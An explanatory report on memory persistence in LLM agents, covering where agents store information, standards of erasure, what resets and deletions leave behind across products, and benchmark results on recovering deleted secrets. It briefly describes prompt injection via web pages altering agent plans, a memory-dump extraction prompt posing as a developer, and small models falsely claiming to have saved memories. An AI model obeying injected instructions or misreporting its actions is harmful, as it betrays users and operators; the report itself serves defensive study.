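# Memory persistence in LLM agents: can a session reset take back what an agent has learned?

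## Where does an agent keep what it has learned, and what would count as taking it back?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM agent is software that calls such a model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a message), and feeds the results into the next call. Memory persistence means that information stays in an agent after the conversation in which the agent received it. For example, a travel assistant has persistent memory if it still has a customer's passport number three months after the booking, even if nobody intended it to keep the number.

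In this report, the operator is whoever runs the agent and can change its memory, settings and software, and the user is the person who talks to it. A session is one continuous run or conversation, and a session reset ends one session and starts the next with an empty conversation.

Resetting the session was mostly enough to make older agents forget. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes how these agents take a task, finish it and discard whatever they picked up along the way, so anyone checking their safety has only a single episode to examine. Other agents carry preferences, task records and credentials from one session to the next, and can still hold this information when their conversation is empty. To judge what a reset takes back, we therefore need to know where the information is stored and what "taking back" should mean.

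### From one call to the next

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, many billions of them in a large model. Ordinary use, such as a conversation, doesn't change them. Anything else the model takes into account has to be in its context window, the text it can read at one time. The model itself retains none of this text after a call ends, so the agent's software has to supply it again for the next call.

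Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer's software sends the whole conversation so far with every request. A developer can include a reply that the model never gave, and the model will carry on from it because it has no record of its own to check. If a user mentions something at nine o'clock and the agent brings it up at noon, the agent has reread the message, or a note based on it, which the software included in a later request.

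One exception is message threads, a beta feature in which Anthropic's server holds the conversation and the developer sends only the new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. This changes who holds the text, but the model still has to read it. Research systems such as TMEM and PEAM, which Ding and colleagues describe, are a more fundamental exception because they write experience into small add-on sets of weights (LoRA adapters). TMEM does so while the agent is working. Much of what follows about deletion would not hold for such systems, because a conversation does leave a trace in their weights.

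*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bigger context window helps an agent recall things within a session, but nothing in the window carries over to future sessions unless something saves it.

### The places where knowledge sits

*AI Meets Brain*, a 2025 survey, divides an LLM's memory into memory in the weights, working memory in the context window, and external storage. This is a good starting point, but the categories are too broad for questions about deletion. "External storage" covers both a text file that the operator can open and erase and a log on another company's servers that the operator will never see. The table uses narrower categories.

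| Place | Who writes it | How long it lasts | Who can delete from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, in training | As long as the model is in use | Nobody, fact by fact; the developer can retrain |
| Context window | The agent's software, afresh for each call | One call | The operator, by leaving text out of the next call |
| KV cache | The server that runs the model | Minutes to about a day | Whoever runs the server |
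| Scratchpad | The model, during a task | Usually until the session ends | The operator |
| Compaction summary | The model, when a conversation grows too long | The rest of the session, or longer if the software saves it | The operator |
| Persistent memory | The model, the user or the operator | Until someone deletes it | The operator; the user, where the product has a control for it |
| Retrieval store | The operator's software | Until someone deletes it | The operator |
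| Logs and backups | The operator's systems and the model provider's | Often weeks; longer where the law demands it | Each company for its own |
| The outside world | The agent's tools, the user, other people | No limit | Whoever owns the other system |

Deleting a database entry can leave a tombstone, a marker recording that the entry is gone. Weights have no equivalent, as Ding and colleagues stress, because a fact in them is a pattern across many numbers, with no row of its own to delete. The context window is much easier to clear than the weights, since the software only has to stop sending the text, but clearing it leaves no record of the erasure and doesn't remove copies stored elsewhere.

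When a model reads text, it computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that let it refer back to earlier words. Servers store these in a KV cache so that they need not process the same text twice. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the company's cache holds these numbers and not the words, and a request can reuse an entry only if its opening text matches exactly. A cache of this kind therefore can't bring a fact into a conversation that doesn't already contain it. It is still a stored trace of the text, though, and the operator has little control over it. On OpenAI's recent models, a developer can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, and the maximum, according to OpenAI's page on data controls, is 24 hours. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that an operator cannot inspect a provider's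 cache and has to rely on the contract.

*Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, groups KV caches with weights as memory that is internal to the model and hard to inspect or edit. This grouping seems right for inspection but is misleading for deletion, because the cache expires within a day or so and the weights do not.

A scratchpad is the set of working notes and plans that an agent writes for itself during a task. Much of it is kept in the conversation. Anthropic tells developers that a reply can include the model's reasoning and its requests for tools, and that during tool use the software must send those parts back unchanged. Compaction happens when the conversation outgrows the context window. The model summarizes the older part, and the software replaces that part with the summary. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, count the scratchpad and the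 summary among the layers of a running agent's state, along with the transcript, the stored memory and the KV cache. Compaction makes deletion harder because the original message may be gone from the window while its content remains in the model's own words, where a search for the original sentence won't find it.

Persistent memory is text or data outside the model that the software loads into later sessions. For example, each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts with a fresh context window. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry knowledge between sessions, which are instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes based on corrections and preferences. Developers who build their own agents can use a similar memory tool. Anthropic explains that the model requests a write to a file in a memory directory and the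 operator's application carries it out. The operator therefore decides where the file is stored and can remove it, which makes deletion easier, at least for that file.

Consumer products give users some of this control. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a paper on erasing chatbot memories, reports that ChatGPT let users delete whole conversations or remove items from its memory summaries, and that Copilot let them delete conversations and individual saved facts. But the paper also describes designs that store the same information in several places and in several forms, some of them shortened. Users can also delete only what they know about. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, separates memories that a user asks for ("remember this") from memories that the agent stores on its own initiative. Users may not think to remove the second kind because they never asked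 for them.

A retrieval store is a searchable collection from which the software fetches relevant pieces into the context. The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The software computes an embedding for the new question and looks for stored ones close to it. Deleting a document changes what the search returns, but it doesn't change summaries or prompts that already drew on the document. Some systems add a semantic cache, which saves finished answers and serves them to the next person who asks nearly the same thing. Darapaneni and colleagues call this one of the commonly forgotten stores. If it isn't cleared, it can keep serving an answer based on a document that has since been deleted.

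Unlike everything above, logs and backups aren't normally read by the agent. A fact in a log won't come up in conversation, but a person with access can read it. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed for safety. Conversations and search indexes that a developer stores on OpenAI's servers stay there until the developer deletes them.

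Information an agent has learned can also persist outside it. An email it has sent is stored on someone else's server, and data it passes to a third-party service falls under that service's retention rules. An agent can also relearn information from sources it is connected to. *What should AI forget?* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI memory, gives the example of Gemini's Personal Intelligence, which can draw on a user's emails, files, calendar and photos. An assistant with this access could lose its whole memory and then relearn a fact from the user's email.

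### One door code and its copies

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives an example of how an agent stores what it learns in several places. A user, Alice, gives her agent the new code for her door, 74200. That evening the agent stores a fact, "Alice's door code is 74200", and a summary of the day that also mentions the code. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry about Alice.

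Alice's message is a source record, an input as the agent received it. The fact, the summary and the profile entry are derived memories, which the agent made from source records. The agent made the fact and the summary directly from the message, but it made the profile entry from the summary without needing to reread the message. A search for items made directly from the message would therefore miss the profile entry. The message's closure is the message together with everything derived from it, directly or through intermediate steps. Here the closure has four members.

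An ordinary memory system doesn't guarantee that anyone can find those four. The profile entry might read "keypad entry, 74200", with no pointer back to the conversation. To trace the entry to its source, the operator needs a provenance graph, which records the items that were in the agent's context when it wrote each later item.

A second layer of copies lies below the four items, which the agent didn't write and users never see. These copies can leave residue, meaning deleted information that someone can still recover. Each derived memory may have an embedding in the search index, and Ameur and colleagues point out that much of a text can be recovered from its embedding. A database that deletes a row often leaves the bytes on disk in a free page until something else overwrites them, and backups made before the deletion still contain the row. Ameur and colleagues also found, in the code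 of mem0, an open-source memory layer for agents, that the delete operation itself creates residue by writing the old text of the deleted memory into a history table.

And if Alice had asked the agent to send the code to her cleaner, there would be one more copy, in the cleaner's inbox.

### Four standards of erasure

Suppose Alice now asks the agent to forget her door code, and the operator agrees. The operator could be promising any of four things, here in order from weakest to strongest:

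1. Silence: the agent does not say the code.
2. Out of reach: the agent cannot retrieve the code, or infer it from what it still has.
3. Unreadable: nobody can read the code from the storage.
4. Never seen: the agent behaves as if it had never seen the code.

The order only works if each standard includes the ones before it. Otherwise, a system could meet a later standard while failing an earlier one. An operator might wipe every disk while a running session still has the code in its context window, so the agent would recite it on request. Or the agent might behave exactly as if Alice had never mentioned a code while an old backup still contains it.

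Silence is the easiest to arrange. The operator adds an instruction, "do not reveal Alice's door code", and a visitor who asks for the code gets a refusal, which gives some protection. But the fact, the summary and the profile entry are all still stored, and the software may go on loading them into the context. A request from another angle, such as "write the cleaner's instructions for getting in", might get the agent to reveal the code. Yao and colleagues describe information in this condition as merely suppressed. The most natural test, asking the agent, can't distinguish suppression from removal.

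The operator deletes the message and its three descendants, along with their embeddings, so that the agent can't retrieve the code. A search for "74200" now finds nothing, but the agent may still be able to work the code out. Suppose one old note gives Alice's previous code, 74218, and another says that she made the new one by changing the last two digits to zeros. Each note looks harmless, because the old code no longer works and the second note contains no code, but together they give 74200. *MemCut* (2026) is a benchmark for what an agent can still derive after a deletion. Its clues come from ordinary business such as a booking, a filing or a dinner, and are kept apart from the message that states the secret outright. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* has a simpler case, in which someone deletes the messages that state a user's location but later messages still reveal it.

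The scope of "cannot" also needs to be defined. If the assistant has access to Alice's mailbox and the email to the cleaner is in it, the assistant can find the code by searching. Under Lin and colleagues' requirement of verified forgetting, an evaluator first declares which stores, access routes and kinds of question the claim covers, then sets a limit on how often the deleted content may show up within those bounds. This is a weaker claim than most people would hope for when they ask for something to be forgotten, but it is probably the only version that anyone can test.

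The unreadable standard assumes an adversary who has the disks, rather than one who can only question the agent. An agent that has no way to reach the code can still fail this standard, because a thief can read "74200" in plain text from a free database page or last night's backup. Ameur and colleagues use a strict version, in which an intruder arrives after the forget request and takes all the storage ever written plus the system's current keys. Overwriting every copy is rarely practical, so the usual method is cryptographic erasure, which means encrypting the data from the start and later destroying the key.

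Even then, what the agent learned can still affect its behaviour. Suppose that after Alice mentioned her keypad, the agent stopped reminding her to take her keys in the morning and wrote itself a note: "no key reminders needed". Nobody could get the code from that note. If the operator deleted every copy of 74200 from every disk, the agent would still treat Alice as someone with a keypad. Yao and colleagues ask that the agent's future behaviour match that of a twin that went through the same history without the forgotten item. That twin would still remind Alice about her keys, so this agent would not meet their standard.

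This last difference hardly matters for a door code, but it matters a good deal for hostile content. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may fold them into its summaries and plans before anyone notices. The operator then needs to undo the change in what the agent intends to do, which none of the three weaker standards requires. Whether the agent can still repeat the attacker's sentence matters little. So the right standard depends on who is asking and why. Silence might satisfy someone worried about a nosy flatmate, but a legal request for erasure goes further. On the reading of Darapaneni and colleagues, India's data protection act of 2023 requires erasure to extend to a document's embeddings, any cache entry that cites it and any summary derived from it.

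### Why this is not machine unlearning

Research on making models forget is older than agents with memories, and most of it concerns the model's weights. Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model without that data, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. Approximate unlearning trains the model a little further so that the influence fades, but Yao and colleagues note that it is hard to verify that this has worked.

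Alice's door code entered the agent after training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, observe that remembering users has become an explicit function of a deployed system and is no longer only a property of the model's weights. The code is stored in files, rows and vectors, each with an address, so the operator can delete a row and check that it has gone. Unlearning would not remove the code, because the weights never contained it. Likewise, deleting memory files would not remove a phone number that the model learned from its training data. Lin and colleagues add a third case, in which the agent gets the fact again through a tool, and neither method prevents that.

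The two problems merge if the operator trains the model further on its own users' conversations. The door code can then enter the weights, where deleting it from the history, memory, caches and embeddings won't remove it. Darapaneni and colleagues regard unlearning as a research result, not yet a deployable control, and their proposed memory policy forbids such training on personal data by default. Without such a rule, an operator could empty every store and still find 74200 in a new memory file the following week, because the model had learned the code in training and wrote it there.

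## What does ending a session erase?

Ending a session removes the conversation from the agent's working state. The software stops sending the model the user's messages, the model's own replies and the tool results, along with any scratchpad notes or compaction summaries that existed only in that conversation. A model whose weights are unchanged then has no information from the conversation. If Alice gave such an agent her door code yesterday and opens a new session today, the agent can only guess the code.

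A reset is a full erasure within the agent if three conditions hold:

1. No persistent memory: the software doesn't load anything from earlier sessions or let the agent search them.
2. No lasting place to write: the agent can't leave a note in a file, calendar, mailbox or database that a later session can read.
3. No background reader: no process goes through old transcripts and turns them into memory.

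An agent that meets all three conditions will behave after a reset as if it had never seen the code. It may still fail the unreadable standard, because logs can contain the conversation. The second condition is probably the easiest to overlook. For example, an operator can switch off a programming agent's memory feature but still let the agent edit project files. If the agent writes the code 74200 into a settings file, it may read it there in the next session.

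### Restarts that don't end the session

Closing the program isn't always a reset. Hermes Agent, developed by Nous Research, is an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines and talk to through apps such as Telegram. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that a chat in a messaging app is deliberately one continuous session, which survives crashes and reboots. It can run for weeks, until the user types a command to start a new one. On the command line, by contrast, every launch starts a new session.

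DataRobot's Agent Assist, which helps developers design and build agents, saves its state whenever it exits and offers to resume at the next launch. According to DataRobot's *Session persistence*, if the user accepts, the software rebuilds a shortened conversation from the most recent messages and a summary of the older ones, and adds a list of decisions to the model's instructions. If the user declines, the new session starts empty, but the old session file stays on disk. The reset command deletes that file, clears the conversation, and sets a flag that stops the automatic save from writing the file back when the program closes.

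Nothing from the old session appears in the model's new conversation, whether the old session was reset or just not resumed, but the two differ for anyone who can read the disk. DataRobot says in its security notes that session files contain no conversation content. This seems inconsistent with its own list of the files' contents, which includes recent messages and a summary of older ones. Operators would do well to open a session file and check.

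### What agents load at the start

Hermes Agent doesn't start blank even after a true reset, because the software copies two memory files into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context) when a session begins. One file holds the agent's own notes (up to 2,200 characters), and the other holds a profile of the user (up to 1,375). The copies in the prompt stay fixed until the next session.

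Suppose the agent writes Alice's code into its notes at noon. The running session's prompt still has the morning's version of the notes, so the new note enters the prompt only after a reset. Likewise, if Alice deletes a note that was there in the morning, it stays in the prompt until she starts a new session. With this design, Alice has to delete the note before she resets, because a reset before the deletion would load the note again.

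Hermes Agent caps the size of its two memory files, but it also stores all its sessions in a database without a size limit, and its search tool returns the original messages. It could find a door code from weeks ago that was never saved to either file. A background review may also save memories after a turn without anyone asking for it. Users can turn off the notification, but this doesn't stop the review from running or saving memories.

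An operator can require approval for each write or switch both files off. Neither setting empties the session database, and switching off the files doesn't affect any third-party memory service the operator has connected. Nous Research also warns that small models often tell the user they have saved something when they haven't, so the user has to open the files to find out what will survive.

OpenClaw, another open-source agent, keeps transcripts of its sessions and turns them into memory entries through a background process called dreaming. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* describes a rule that operators can write to exclude certain sessions from dreaming, such as those triggered by incoming Gmail messages. The rule applies only to future intake, so existing memories remain.

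Removing existing memories requires a separate forget command, which deletes the entries that the software can trace to the chosen sessions. The command also records those sessions as forgotten, so that the next round of dreaming doesn't write the same memories again from the same transcripts. The transcripts remain, and even deleting a session ordinarily leaves an archived copy. An exclusion rule doesn't stop the excluded session from editing the memory file directly if its tools allow that, so an operator who wants to keep emails out of memory has to restrict the tools as well.

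Developers can also buy this kind of memory as a service. Cloudflare's *Agent Memory* extracts facts, events, instructions and tasks from conversations and stores them in profiles, which can belong to one user or a whole team. With a team profile, something Alice tells the agent could appear in a colleague's session, and nothing she does to her own conversation would prevent it.

### What chat assistants carry over

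The company that provides a chat assistant such as ChatGPT is its operator, and users have only the controls that the company offers. In late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot could all carry information from one chat to the next.

ChatGPT has the widest range of sources. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT also has a background process called dreaming, unrelated to OpenClaw's, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025 and rebuilt in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the process reads many conversations and keeps a combined memory up to date. For example, it can change a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to record that they went. ChatGPT can therefore reword a derived memory long after the chat it came from has ended.

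Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains, and on paid plans it can also search old chats. Gemini draws on past chats too, and free users got this feature in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes Gemini's list of saved facts, which users can edit. Copilot combines saved memories with inferences from the chat history, and Microsoft stores both in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox.

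Deleting a chat often doesn't delete the memories that came from it. This is true of saved memories in ChatGPT and Copilot, and of Claude's memory topics. Under Claude's older design, which only a few organisations still have, Anthropic removed deleted conversations from the memory summary within 24 hours. The newer design makes a fact available in the next chat, but the user now has to delete the chat and the memory separately.

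Unlike Copilot's saved memories, its inferences lose a piece of information within seven days if the user deletes every chat that mentioned it. Deleting a Gemini chat also deletes documents and apps that the user created in it, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. A public link to the chat remains until the user deletes it separately.

Conversely, deleting a saved memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then check archived chats, files and connected apps. Another option, "Don't mention this again", makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up but doesn't delete it from its source. Because the fact could still come up, this option doesn't guarantee silence, the weakest of the four standards.

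Turning memory off does not necessarily delete what was saved. Claude users can pause memory, which keeps existing memories for later, or reset it, which permanently deletes them all. Search of past chats is a separate setting, so Claude may still quote an old conversation after a reset if search is left on. In the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft keeps saved memories until the user deletes them, even if the user has turned memory off.

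In Microsoft 365, turning off personalization from chat history deletes Copilot's inferences only after 30 days. Microsoft (2026) warns that Copilot restores them if the user turns the setting back on within that time. The company presents the delay as protection against data loss, and for most people it probably is, but it also means that a fact the user meant to erase can return.

An organisation can have Copilot chats deleted after three months, but its retention rules don't apply to Copilot's memory, so what Copilot learned from those chats can remain. Anthropic applies some organisations' retention periods to Claude's memory, except for project memory. The period restarts whenever an entry changes, so an entry that Claude keeps updating can outlast the chat it came from.

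### Temporary chats

A temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat, stays out of the user's history and adds nothing to memory. This is the closest that these products come to the three conditions for a full erasure, but a temporary chat may still have access to existing memories. Since late August 2026, as Notebookcheck reported at the time, ChatGPT has let users choose between a personalized temporary chat, which can read existing memories, and an unpersonalized one, which can't. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user has to choose before the first message. An unpersonalized chat can't show whether a deletion worked. If Alice asks for her door code in one, ChatGPT won't be able to give it, even if the code is still in her saved memories.

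9to5Google (2025) reported when Google introduced Gemini's temporary chats that they don't give personalized answers. Copilot's temporary chats don't use memory either. Besides incognito chats, Claude has a setting that turns memory off for a single chat. That chat stays in the user's history, and Claude can still find it when searching from another conversation, so the setting offers less protection than an incognito chat.

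If a user saves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, it becomes a regular chat, and ChatGPT may draw on it in later conversations. If a customized version of ChatGPT sends data to another company, that company's retention policy applies to the data it receives.

The provider still holds a copy for a while. OpenAI may keep one for up to 30 days and Google for 72 hours, while Anthropic keeps one for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. At work, the employer may have access too. Microsoft lets administrators find temporary Copilot chats just as they find normal ones. An organisation's rules in Vault, Google's archiving service, apply even to temporary and deleted Gemini chats, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*.

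### Old information in a short window

Someone who distrusts all these stores might instead limit what the model reads. With a sliding window, the software sends the model only the last few messages each time, so older ones drop out. This works like a small reset after every exchange and seems to guarantee that old information disappears.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* gives a counterexample, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-nano and a window of five messages. The user's city comes up in message 1. When the model writes message 8, its window holds only messages 3 to 7, yet its reply still reveals where the user lives. The model wrote message 4 while message 1 was in the window, and message 4 was still in the window when it wrote message 8. A reply can pass on the city without naming it. For example, a remark about swimming in the Seine would suggest Paris.

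The paper defines this kind of dependence precisely. Message *m* taints a later reply if *m* was in the context when the model wrote that reply, or if there is a chain from one to the other in which each message was in the context of the next. Applied to a five-message window, with the user's messages at odd numbers and the model's replies at even ones, the definition gives the following:

| Reply | Messages in view | How message 1 can reach it |
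|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Directly |
| 4 | 1–3 | Directly |
| 6 | 1–5 | Directly |
| 8 | 3–7 | Through replies 4 and 6 |
| 10 | 5–9 | Through replies 6 and 8 |

The pattern continues as long as the conversation does, because every window contains at least one earlier reply that message 1 has tainted. Taint means only that information could have passed along the chain, so reply 10 might be about the weather and contain no trace of the city. The example is a single short conversation, which shows that a fact can outlive its message but not how often that happens. Still, an operator can't conclude that the content of message 1 is gone just because the message has left the window.

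Compaction has the same effect by design. In a sliding window, an old fact survives only if a reply happens to repeat or hint at it. A compaction summary is meant to carry forward whatever seems important, which may well include a door code.

Suppose Alice gives the agent her code on Monday in a Hermes chat that runs all week. The first compaction replaces her message with a summary that includes the code. By Wednesday the conversation is too long again, so the model writes a new summary from the first one and the messages since. On Friday the agent might still have the code, although the code has appeared only in summaries since Monday.

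This makes it hard to remove one fact from a long session. Each summary depends on every message that went into it, and each later reply depends on the summary. Under the paper's strict definition, deleting Alice's message would mean deleting the summary and everything the model wrote after reading it. Ending the session is much simpler, but it works only if the summary existed nowhere else. DataRobot's assistant, for example, carries the summary into the next session when a user resumes.

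### Designs by what survives a reset

In the table, "reset" means that the next conversation starts empty, except in the first row, where the user only restarts the program. The last column shows what a user or operator would have to do to make the old information inaccessible to the agent.

| Design | Example | What survives | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restart continues the same session | Hermes Agent in a messaging app | The conversation, compacted if it is long | Start a new session, then treat it as memory files with searchable sessions |
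| Nothing carries over | An agent that meets all three conditions | Logs, which the agent doesn't read | Nothing |
| Saved session with an offer to resume | DataRobot's assistant, if the user declines | The old session file, on disk | Use the reset command to delete the file |
| Memory files with searchable sessions | Hermes Agent | Two short files and a database of all sessions | Remove the notes and the stored sessions, then start a new session |
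| Background process that reads transcripts | OpenClaw | Memory entries, transcripts and archives | Run the forget command, check for memories it couldn't trace, and deal with transcripts separately |
| Saved memories with access to past chats | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot | Memories, old chats and any connected apps | Delete the memory and the chat, then check files and connected apps |
| Temporary chat | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot | The provider's copy, for 72 hours, 30 days or as long as an employer's rules require | Nothing, unless the user saved the chat or a tool sent the information elsewhere |

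## What is left when a stored memory is deleted?

Suppose the operator deletes Alice's message about her door code from the memory store. Unlike Alice, who depends on a settings page, the operator can check that the message is gone. But two kinds of residue may remain. The agent may have copied the code into other memories, such as the stored fact, the daily summary and the profile entry. The store may also contain clues, which are records that the agent didn't make from the message but that let a reader work out the code.

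Copies are part of the message's closure, so an operator with a complete provenance graph can find them all. Clues are outside the closure, since a clue may be older than the message and the agent recorded no connection between the two while writing its memories.

Ding and colleagues describe decay as the dominant approach to forgetting. The software gives a record less weight over time, so it comes up less often, but the record stays in the store and the right query still retrieves it. Other designs let a user delete a memory but leave in place the summaries and embeddings that the agent made from it.

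### Copies in summaries

Chen and colleagues measured how often a copy survives. They took 50 chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants, and planted three canaries (made-up secrets) in each. They put each canary, a sentence such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in a user message unrelated to the test's question. There are about 5.6 billion possible tokens, so a model that repeats the right one almost certainly got it from memory.

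The agent's searchable memory held the user's messages as written, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of each session. After each deletion, the researchers asked the agent for the token, asked what it remembered about the user, and gave it instructions posing as a developer's request for a memory dump. They tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the share of canaries the researchers recovered when the memory held key facts.

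| What the operator does | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Scrubs the original messages only | 21% | 22% |
| Scrubs the messages and has the model summarize them again | 0% | 0% |
| Scrubs messages and summaries, and drops any entry left empty | 0% | 0% |
| Replaces the canary with a redaction marker in messages and summaries | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original messages was no better than doing nothing (the difference between 20% and 22% is well within the margin of error). This is almost inevitable, since the agent was answering from the summaries, which the deletion didn't touch. The size of the remaining effect is more informative, as is the fact that each of three quite different treatments of the summary reduced it to zero. But those zeros come from only 50 histories, so the true rate could still be a few percent.

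The summaries had already lost most of the canaries before any deletion. At that point, Chen and colleagues recovered 79% of the canaries from Gemma and 70% from GPT-4o-mini when memory held the original messages, compared with about 20% when it held key facts. They explain that summarizing tends to drop random strings and keep facts the model can paraphrase.

Relevance probably matters too. A token that a user mentions in passing doesn't look like a key personal fact. Exact details covered by the benchmark's own questions did much better. Gemma's recall of them fell only from about 40% to 37% when key facts replaced the messages. A door code that Alice gives her agent on purpose is more like those details than a canary, so I expect the chance of a copy to be higher than one in five.

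### What a search for the exact words misses

Counting only exact matches makes the scoring reliable but hides some failures. If Alice's new code appears in the daily summary only as "the old one with zeros for the last two digits", a search for 74200 finds nothing and the deletion passes the test. The redaction method misses the paraphrase too, because it replaces the canary only where that exact string appears. Summarizing again from cleaned messages is safer, since the new summary can draw only on what the messages still contain. But as Ameur and colleagues point out, if Alice repeated the code in another message, forgetting the first message leaves the code in the other one.

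Their experiments suggest how much a search for exact text can miss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the memory for conversations containing 35 planted secrets. It copied the exact secret into a derived memory in 14 cases, but the secret's topic in 22. When a model with 7 billion parameters wrote the memory and the operator made only the original messages unreadable, an attacker who held all the files recovered 67 of 71 secrets.

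That is far above the one-fifth that Chen and colleagues found. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one attacker reads files while the other can only question the agent, and the planted secrets differ. Still, agents clearly don't copy secrets at a standard rate. In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a single direct question recovered the deleted fact in about two thirds of cases when the memory was hierarchical.

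Exact matching is also an unreliable way to choose what to delete. An operator who searches for "74200" won't find "742 00". In *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, Yang (2026) tested thirteen memory configurations on 385 difficult cases. Configurations that deleted by fixed rules, without a language model, passed at most 5% of the cases where the same identifier appeared with different capitals, spaces or separators, and none of the cases where a name appeared in two scripts.

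Using a model to standardize identifiers when the agent stored them solved those cases, but it didn't help with requests that needed judgment, such as deleting alice@x without also deleting alice.smith@x. Calling a model during deletion helped with both and raised the pass rate from about 70% to over 93%, excluding cases that required editing part of a record. Each case then took about 2.3 seconds, compared with less than 0.2 seconds for fixed rules, which seems acceptable for something operators rarely do.

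The canary experiment also did not test whether an attacker could rebuild the scrubbed messages from their embeddings. When Chen and colleagues scrubbed only the original messages, they left the old embeddings in place, but they tested what the agent would say. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) warns that the risk of reconstruction remains even for organisations that keep only embeddings in order to store less personal data.

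### Three harmless records

Now suppose that the operator has found and deleted every copy, including the paraphrases. Three other records about Alice remain:

1. In March she wrote that her door code was 74218.
2. In June she said that she had changed the code but kept the first three digits.
3. A week later she joked that the new code ends in two zeros.

Together, the three records give 74200. They form what *MemCut* calls a sufficient set, a combination of records that reveals the secret only when all of them are present. Deleting any one of the three is enough to prevent this.

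Then the operator finds a fourth record, a locksmith's invoice that also lists 74218. The invoice can replace the March message, so there are now two sufficient sets. Deleting the March message alone no longer helps, but deleting record 2 or record 3 still does, because both sets contain them. A cut is a selection of records that includes at least one from every sufficient set, and the minimal cut is the smallest such selection. Here it is either record 2 or record 3, so the operator can keep the other three records.

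In the benchmark, a deletion succeeds if it removes every record that states the secret and also makes a cut, which means removing at least one record from every sufficient set. If *X* is the set of deleted records and *D* is the set of records that state the secret, the condition is that *D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set *S*.

This simplifies by treating a secret as either derivable or not. If the operator deletes record 3, a thief who reads the other records knows the first three digits and has 100 codes to try instead of 100,000. If the operator deletes record 2, the thief might well guess that Alice changed only the end.

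### Secrets that only seem forgotten

The benchmark contains 456 hand-designed secrets in 15 long fictional conversations. Each conversation covers one to three months of work, family and social life, with about 2,900 messages on average. GPT-6 wrote the dialogue from the authors' outlines. A typical secret has eight clues, each in a different session, and these form about 16 sufficient sets. The minimal cut averages three messages and never exceeds five. Each secret also has about 27 look-alikes, messages that resemble the clues but don't support the secret.

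To check the design, the authors gave a model all the clues for each secret, and it recovered 96–99% of them. It recovered none when given only the best single clue or no memory at all. The questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option differs from the answer in one detail. The model may decline to answer, and it has to choose correctly with the options in two different orders.

There are two measures of what survives a deletion. Native recovery is the share of secrets that the model gets right when the agent's own search supplies the records. Residual recovery is the share that the same model gets right when the testers hand it every surviving record that came from the clues or from the message stating the secret. The hidden-risk share compares them:

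hidden-risk share = (residual recovery − native recovery) ÷ residual recovery

The table shows one of the 20 combinations of memory design and model. In this one, the memory stores messages word for word and retrieves them one at a time, and the model is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| What the operator deletes | Native recovery | Residual recovery | Hidden-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |
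| The message stating the secret, and anything derived from it | 59.9% | 98.2% | 39.1% |
| The same, plus the ten messages that search ranks highest | 22.6% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| The same, plus ten messages that the model picks from twenty search results | 10.3% | 44.3% | 76.7% |

In the last row, about 202 of the 456 secrets could still be recovered from the store (44.3% residual recovery), but the agent's own search led to the answer for only about 47 (10.3% native recovery). An operator who tested the deletion by asking the agent would have missed roughly three quarters of the recoverable secrets ((44.3 − 10.3) ÷ 44.3 = 76.7%).

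The other combinations follow the same pattern. *MemCut* tests five memory designs, each with four models. Two of the designs store the conversation word for word, and three also summarize or rewrite it. Deleting the message that stated the secret, along with everything derived from it, left residual recovery at 85–99%. Deleting ten more messages with a model's guidance left it at 39–76%. Ten deletions were enough to remove every clue to any one of the secrets, so the limit on deletions doesn't explain the remaining recovery.

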